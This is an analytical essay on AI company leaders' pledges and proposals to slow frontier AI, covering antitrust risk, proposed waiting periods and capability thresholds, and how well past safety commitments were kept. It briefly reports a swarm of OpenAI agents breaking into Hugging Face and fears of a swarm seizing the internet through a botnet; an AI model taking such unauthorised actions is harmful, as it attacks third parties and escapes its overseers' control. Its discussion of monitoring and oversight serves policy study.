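The subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that the agreement made paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July employees' letter as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

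The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, not merely that they expressed the same opinion in public. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but this was a procedural decision (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even these plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

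### Which refusals the law could explain

Competition law gives an executive almost no reason to refuse to sign a public warning. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, for example, said nothing in it about what their companies would produce or when.

Competition law is also a poor reason to refuse to sign a request to government. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for US support for an international effort, which is ordinary lobbying, although the lawsuit shows that a signature may later be cited in a complaint. An executive could sign the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence as a request for legislation, since it does not ask companies to agree on anything among themselves. Competition law therefore doesn't explain why the leading American executives didn't sign it.

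The March 2023 pause letter called on the laboratories to stop together, and on governments to step in only if they didn't. If several chief executives had signed and then stopped training, a plaintiff could have argued that the letter was an agreement between them. Altman could reasonably have objected on legal grounds, but he criticised the letter's technical detail instead.

A pledge to pause if rivals also pause is the hardest case. One executive's statement about what his company would do is not an agreement, but if his rivals reply with matching promises, a court could treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to legal action. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had suggested on a public call with analysts that the company would end a price war if its only rival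 cooperated.

Competition law gives Anthropic a possible legal reason to write that it would "expect" to pause rather than "commit" to pausing, though it is not known to have given that reason. Campaigners could reduce the legal risk by asking each company to promise to support a law requiring all of them to pause, and to obey it once it passes. The pledge would then depend on legislation rather than on a deal between rivals.

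A private agreement on training dates would carry the most legal risk. Two companies that secretly agreed to start their next training runs in March would be limiting their output without any public process or safety test to justify it. A competent lawyer would advise against it, so Altman had good reason to worry in July about a slowdown that looked like collusion.

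## What have chief executives signed or proposed instead?

Since the summer of 2026, the chief executives of the largest AI companies have backed several texts about slowing AI down, some of which they wrote themselves. Most are requests to governments or proposals for all developers, so a company that supports them can carry on much as before until a legislature or its rivals act. A few require the company to make changes right away. The most important of these is a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

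### A request to Washington

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made one request, that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers asked for tools to slow AI research done by AI systems, not AI products in general. They named no agency, budget or deadline, so the government could pay for a small research project and say it had met the request. No signer promised to use the tools once they existed.

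The list of signatories grew quickly, from 1,134 in The Next Web's early count to 1,171 on the letter's website on 29 July and, according to Nolan, more than 1,200 that afternoon. Amodei signed the letter and Altman did not, but both their companies endorsed it.

Some signers did want a pause, contrary to Wildeford's impression. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. People who disagree about a pause could all sign the letter because it commits them only to wanting the option.

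### Promises without a law

Amodei went further in his September essay, because one of the three steps he proposed was a promise that Anthropic made on the spot.

He gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

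He first wants every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators, who would check safety practices and report incidents. He suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Next, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators, since the other steps depend on rivals and governments.

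Altman replied that he agreed with the essay and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express. He also promised that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in. The evaluators can check this themselves, because they will know if the company refuses them access. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports, but this did not commit them to anything, and neither is known to have made the same promise.

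Some critics saw the essay as marketing for Anthropic's public share offering. The timing gave them reason to be suspicious, but Amodei asked for much tougher rules two weeks after the shares began trading, when there was no longer an offering to promote.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text that none of the companies had published as its own. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

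Meta could sign the accord even though Zuckerberg had opposed coordination two weeks earlier, because a company can hire an auditor without consulting its rivals. The accord also suited Trump, who had written that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Because it was voluntary, he could sign it without giving any regulator new powers.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic was already working with evaluators when Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps". Anthropic had promised to work with these evaluators 17 days before the accord, so their work is not evidence that the accord changed anything. By December, little was on the public record about the auditors and board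 committees.

### Laws that could stop a training run

Until June 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring transparency, such as California's SB 53. That month, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it proposed a much stronger federal law. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

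The US standards body that Hassabis proposed in July was milder. It would resemble FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Zvi collected the reactions in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models were dangerous but no plan for what to do next.

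Soares was a little unfair, since Hassabis had suggested that the labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged. But a slowdown that labs might coordinate is weak protection when a test has just shown that a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's June proposal, an agency could stop the model's release whether or not the other labs agreed.

Amodei extended the idea on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

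- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
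- A company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless its safety measures had improved to match.

The last two principles go furthest, because they could delay or stop the work that frontier companies consider most valuable. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". Control rods keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

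An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison works. Suppose an AI system takes three months to build its successor, so a company gets four generations a year. If a rule makes the company wait 60 days before putting each new model to work, a generation takes about five months and the company gets 2.4 a year. If automation then cuts the building time to one month, the company would get four generations a year instead of the twelve it would get without the rule. A 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast AI became at building AI.

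In practice the wait would slow a company less than this. Its researchers could keep working with the previous model, which might already be very good at research. A company could also improve its models in many small steps, each too small to count as "much more capable". Legislators would have to define that phrase carefully, perhaps so that it covers the total improvement since the last wait.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it doesn't use that model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei proposes. He presents the trial as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, so Anthropic could drop it without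 breaking a promise.

Zvi supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much force. He asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

The choice of agency is a more practical problem. Amodei suggests that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, could set the capability thresholds. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An agency that small would struggle to challenge the safety case for a model that cost far more than its annual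 budget to train. It would probably have to rely on the companies' own tests, although Amodei writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution.

Congress may take the proposal more seriously than it would have a year ago. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

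### Limits that others would have to agree on

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

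They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would mainly be about monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They would measure capability by perplexity and other tests.

Altman and Brockman address their proposal to other laboratories more than to legislators. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't. Amodei has answered the last two questions, at least in outline, by proposing that an agency have the power to stop a model.

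OpenAI has already published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though rivals could learn something from the figures. Outsiders cannot check the numbers, however, because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code. Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. And it compares one model with another, whereas Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people but don't explain how to put a person on the same scale.

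According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged on X that the proposal was a high-level idea with much still missing, and that the details "will matter a lot". He said it was not a natural position for him to be excited about. He also wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

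On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an agreement between governments. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about the risks they find; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands.

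Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement and said that human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology were essential, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). He said he looked forward to working with governments to balance AI's potential against its risks. He made no specific commitment for Google DeepMind, and there was no treaty text for him to accept or reject.

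The compact would bind companies only if governments turned it into law. The G20 includes the United States, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The leaders would not sign it until their summit in November 2027, at least two months after the period in which Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards much sooner, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

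### How the proposals differ from a ban

Altman did not sign the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but his own proposal overlaps with it. He now wants developers to demonstrate safeguards and society to decide how far AI should surpass people, which is similar to the statement's two conditions. He and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

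The prohibition would require developers to stop until both conditions held, while the OpenAI proposal would let them continue until they reached a limit that nobody has set yet. The table compares the prohibition with the other texts.

| Text | When a limit would start | When it would end | Who decides | Cost to a company that backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition statement, October 2025 | As soon as governments banned the work | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified | Its plan to build superintelligence |
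| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No limit, only tools for setting one | Does not apply | The US government and its partners | Nothing directly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No limit on training | Does not apply | Each company, with its auditor | An auditor, internal controls and a board committee |
| Amodei's waiting period | When a company trains a much more capable model | After 60–90 days, unless an agency extends it | Congress, then an agency | Two to three months without the model's help on its successor |
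| Amodei's capability thresholds | When a model is too capable for its safeguards | When the safeguards meet the standard | An agency | Possibly a halt to training or release |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | At thresholds agreed later | When the developer shows sufficient safeguards | Laboratories, with an undefined role for society | Unknown until someone sets a threshold |
| Manchester Compact | Not drafted yet | Not drafted yet | G20 governments | Unknown |

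A company would have some control over how long Amodei's limits lasted. If an agency blocked a training run, the company could put more people on safety until it met the standard. Under the prohibition, a company could do the same work and still have to wait for scientists to agree and for the public to change its mind. An executive who believes his own staff can solve the safety problem would find Amodei's limits much easier to accept.

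### Do executives accept only texts that bind everyone or nobody?

Chief executives seem willing to support laws that would bind every developer and statements that bind nobody. Amodei's proposed legislation is an example of the first, and the 2023 warning and the July 2026 letter are examples of the second. This would also explain why they avoided the pause letter, which asked companies to stop before any law bound their rivals.

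The October 2025 statement is the clearest counterexample. The leaders of the large American developers did not sign it, even though it called for a prohibition, which would normally mean a law that applies to everyone. Embedded evaluators are a counterexample in the other direction, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit them without a law.

Executives also support laws that mainly restrict other companies. Amodei and OpenAI back three bills on technology exports, including one that would ban Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban would hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic could still buy the chips.

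More accurately, executives support a text if they can keep developing more powerful models under it, even if more slowly. This fits the evaluators, the accord and Amodei's legislation, as well as the refusals to sign the pause letter and the prohibition.

There are exceptions to this too. Musk signed the pause letter while he was setting up an AI company, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the prohibition while running one. Neither company was leading the field at the time, so stopping everyone might have hurt them less than it would have hurt OpenAI. Hassabis, who runs a leading laboratory, has said he thinks he would support a collective pause.

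The evidence is also thinner than the number of texts suggests. Amodei and Altman wrote several of them, and people naturally support their own proposals. Executives could accept or refuse only five: the warning, the pause letter, the prohibition, the employees' letter and the accord. Many different rules would fit five cases equally well.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was using fear to get rules that would help it and damage start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that if rules apply only to laboratories with many lawyers, those laboratories will write the rules and shut others out.

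Amodei proposes exempting small companies. Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a very large model. The largest companies would lobby over where to set the thresholds.

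Other parts of the plan don't look like capture. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that followed the federal ones from lawsuits.

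The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most if Congress applied it as Anthropic does, only to models that advance the frontier. A company in second place could start using its new model immediately while the leader waited. This doesn't prove that Amodei's motives are pure, but it would be an odd rule for a leading company to propose to protect its lead.

Le Pogam also points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is the better objection, because an agency that could stop any training run would have great power over the companies, and a president could use that power to punish a company he disliked. Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model. Legislators could also let companies appeal to a court and require the agency to publish its reasons.

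### "They could just stop"

Sinofsky made the opposite complaint about the July letter, that the executives who signed it did not need Washington's help to stop. The letter cites competitive pressure as the reason they do. Experts told Nolan that companies also wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

Sinofsky's point has little force against most of the signers, who were employees with no authority to stop anything, but it is much stronger against Amodei, who later delayed Anthropic's next model without any new law. Altman and Brockman wrote in their November essay that OpenAI's September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they had made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

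As Sinofsky said, the companies could have stopped for a few weeks in July. They could also have begun building the tools they were asking the government for. Schulman's comment beside his signature amounts to the same advice. A company doesn't need the government's permission to record how much computing power each training run uses in a form an outside evaluator could check, and it would lose very little of its lead by doing so.

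## Do AI companies act differently after signing?

AI companies have mostly kept their promises to publish something, though often late or in a weak form. They have been much less reliable about promises to stop work, and by July 2026 four of the leading developers had weakened theirs. Even when a company did what it promised, outsiders can seldom tell whether the promise was the reason.

### How to tell whether a signature mattered

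A signature changes a company's conduct only if the company then does something it would not otherwise have done. Observers can easily get this wrong. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If he had signed the pause letter three weeks earlier, many people would have credited it with a gap in training that OpenAI was planning anyway.

Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. A careful company loses little by signing a safety promise, because it already does most of what the promise requires. The signers will then look safer than the non-signers even if no company has changed anything. This is a selection effect, because the two groups differed before anyone signed.

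Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of twenty companies promise to let outsiders test their models. Seven of the signers and two of the non-signers were already doing so beforehand, and a year later eight signers and three non-signers do. Each group has gained one company, so the promise has made no visible difference, although the later figures alone would make it seem to have worked very well.

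To rule this out, a researcher would have to find out what both groups were doing before anyone signed. No known study of AI companies does this. The next best evidence is timing, such as several companies publishing a document just before the date they had agreed on.

A warning is even harder to test, because a company can hardly break it. Signers of the 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI could have doubled its safety staff or dismissed them all without contradicting this. An observer can only ask whether a company acts as if its leaders believed what they signed.

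### Principles, a pause letter and a warning

The earliest promises were the vaguest. In January 2017, researchers at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles for AI. The institute had surveyed participants in advance, and small groups then discussed and rewrote the drafts. When GeekWire reported on the principles, more than 800 people had endorsed them, including Hassabis and Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI.

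One of the principles was that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Another was that systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Neither principle included a deadline or defined "corner-cutting" or "strict".

Some of the companies did later set up an industry association for cooperating on safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. But that was six years after Asilomar and in the same month that all four promised the White House to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety practices. The White House promise is the more likely cause because it was newer and more specific. Musk's xAI was not a member at the end of 2024, although Musk had endorsed the principle on cooperation.

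Musk also signed the March 2023 pause letter while he was founding xAI. The six-month pause that the signers asked for would have ended in late September, but by July, Fortune (2023) was reporting that he had launched the company, which he called a bid to "understand the universe" and prevent the extinction of mankind.

Musk may have kept to the letter's terms, even though he entered a race that he had just asked others to slow down. The signers asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, Grok-1, which came out in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4.

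His signature was also a poor predictor of how xAI would later treat safety. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

The companies whose leaders signed the May 2023 warning went on training stronger models, which the warning did not rule out. Their conduct on safety staffing and lobbying is more revealing, because one might expect people who feared extinction to spend money on preventing it and to support laws meant to prevent it.

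In July 2023, five weeks after the warning, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever, who had signed the warning, co-led the team. But OpenAI had probably begun planning the team before anyone signed, since five weeks is a short time to plan one.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when both its leaders had left. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. The promise of 20% was much more precise than the warning, but nobody outside the company could see how much computing power the team was getting.

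SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is the best test of whether companies lobby differently after signing. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Hassabis and Altman had signed the warning, yet Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Among those who had not signed, Meta opposed the bill and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it.

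So a reader who knew only which leaders had signed the warning could not have guessed which companies would support the law. This is only one bill, and someone worried about extinction could still hold OpenAI's position that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. But two years later, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also thought that what leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said in public diverged from their companies' positions on legislation.

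### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights and report publicly on what the models could and could not do.

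Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

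The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
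| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government |
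| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The average depends on Palantir, which has 0% in one part of the paper and 100% in another |

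The highest score, for marking audio and image output, is misleading. The average among the eight companies that made audio or image models was 84%. That is still the best result in the study, but many of these companies were following an industry standard that had its own supporters.

Every company described its models' abilities, which companies do anyway to sell their products. Far fewer published safety evaluations, which may put customers off. The indicators that every company met are therefore the weakest evidence that the commitments changed anything.

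Low scores also need careful reading, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have been protecting its weights well without publishing how. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that for each security indicator, at least one company had publicly shown that it met it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

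The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The first version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never built one had technically promised very little.

In the study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect.

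The scores support them. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was a start-up outside the Forum. It scored 37%, below the September average, despite signing early. The large developers probably scored higher because they had more staff, more to document and more people watching them.

The study cannot show how much the commitments achieved, because it covers only companies that signed and has no scores from before they signed. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, which nobody required in 2023, partly so that readers can tell what the companies changed.

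### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, the UK and South Korea organised a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, 16 companies there each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, each company would set out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. In the most extreme cases, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough.

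Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one update adding names, on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. The table separates these four from the original signers because it would be unfair to criticise them for missing a deadline that was so close. It combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around the time of the deadline, with its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

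| What the company published | Original 16 signers | Four later signers |
|---|---|---|
| A framework by around the deadline | 10, counting xAI's draft | 1 (Magic) |
| A framework later, by December 2025 | 0 | 1 (Nvidia) |
| A different kind of document | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| No framework by December 2025 | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI) | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |

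Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so the promise did not cause them to write one. Seven other original signers published a framework after promising to. Four of them (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) did so in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

This is the best evidence that a collective promise has changed what AI companies do. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, since European regulators were also preparing rules that would require one. But four rivals probably wouldn't have finished in the same fortnight without a shared deadline. xAI published a draft, apparently because it had run out of time.

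The companies that missed the deadline mostly faced no consequences. Mistral and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded companies in July 2026. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, the strictest text of all, even though his company has left a much easier promise unkept for more than a year.

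He may have had reasons for both. Z.ai told the institute it looks to the Chinese government for guidance on extreme risks, and none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But his case is a reason not to treat a signature as a sign of how a company is run.

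### What the frameworks contained

Signers had promised to do more than publish a framework. Nine days after the French summit opened, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original signers, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one component of the commitments. This standard is strict because it counts a company that missed one component as failing, just like a company that published nothing.

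*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later review, uses a finer scale. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

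Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so a low score for a new industry is not surprising. The more telling figure is 54%, the score a company would get by adopting the best practice already in use at any of the 12. The paper also found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do in a crisis, or check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

The promise to stop was the most important part of the Seoul text, and several companies left it out of their frameworks. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks, all except those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and only Cohere's had neither.

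Even companies that wrote down when they would stop chose the thresholds themselves and could raise them later. A company that signed the Seoul commitments therefore never has to break its promise openly. It can decide that a risk it once called intolerable is now acceptable, publish new thresholds and remain in compliance.

It is also hard to know whether companies follow their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, says adherence "often remains unclear" and proposes that companies hire outsiders to check. It names only Anthropic and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, as having committed to commission such reviews. Reviewers would need at least access to internal records, which none of the studies described here had.

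### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its most important promise on its own, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework by any AI company. Anthropic promised to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to apply stronger safeguards to any model that had one. If its models were advancing faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

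A model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

This is reasonable evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. The company had written down the threshold in advance, and the safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions. But Anthropic also chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it might have added the safeguards anyway to avoid a scandal. As far as is known, the harder part of the promise, to stop training, has not taken effect.

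Anthropic removed that part in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent.

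Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to its policy document, which PC Gamer quoted. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a serious argument about what a company should do, but a weak explanation of why Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic already had rivals ahead of it in September 2023, when it promised to pause knowing that OpenAI and Google had made no such promise. By 2026 its models were much closer to the abilities that would trigger a pause, so keeping the promise might soon have become expensive.

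Some people who promoted policies of this kind say one company pausing alone was never the main aim. They hoped governments would use the companies' best practices as the starting point for regulation. The policies' designers may have intended this, but customers, employees and legislators had read a promise to pause and could not have known that the designers considered it secondary.

Critics disagreed about how bad the change was. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments good enough. But he thought breaking a promise officially was more honest than breaking it silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release.

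GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, comes to a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a commitment it won't follow. It values the new reports, although Anthropic mostly writes them about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without offering anything in return.

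Part of this worry came true. By July, the Future of Life Institute counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI had already added its clause about adjusting safeguards in response to rivals.

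The Seoul text makes no exception for rivals' actions. A company that signed it but now decides whether to pause based on what its competitors do has at least moved away from what it told the British and South Korean governments. Neither government is known to have objected.

GovAI and Zvi are right that honesty is worth something, but if a company may withdraw a promise as soon as it expects not to keep it, the promise gives no protection in the one situation people wanted it for. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, three months after version 3.0, so a rival or a regulator would be unwise to plan around the details of any one version.

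In the year Anthropic dropped the pledge, it held back one model for four months and put off training another, though no promise required it to do either. Had the pledge still been in force, campaigners could have cited both delays as proof that it worked. The company seems to have been fairly willing to slow down for weeks or months with or without a promise, but unwilling to be bound to stop for longer.

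### Which promises companies kept

A fixed deadline seems to have helped most in getting companies to follow through. The Seoul signers had to publish a safety framework by a set date, and most of the original 16 did. The Asilomar principles and the 2023 White House commitments had no deadlines, and years later outsiders were still arguing about what would count as compliance. Critics can also object when a company misses a deadline, as the Midas Project did when xAI missed its own for a finished framework.

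Companies did better on promises with public results than on promises about their internal practices. Anyone can check whether Meta has a framework on its website, but nobody outside OpenAI could see how much computing power the superalignment team received. The difference may partly be an illusion, since a company that keeps a promise internally gets no credit in a study of public documents.

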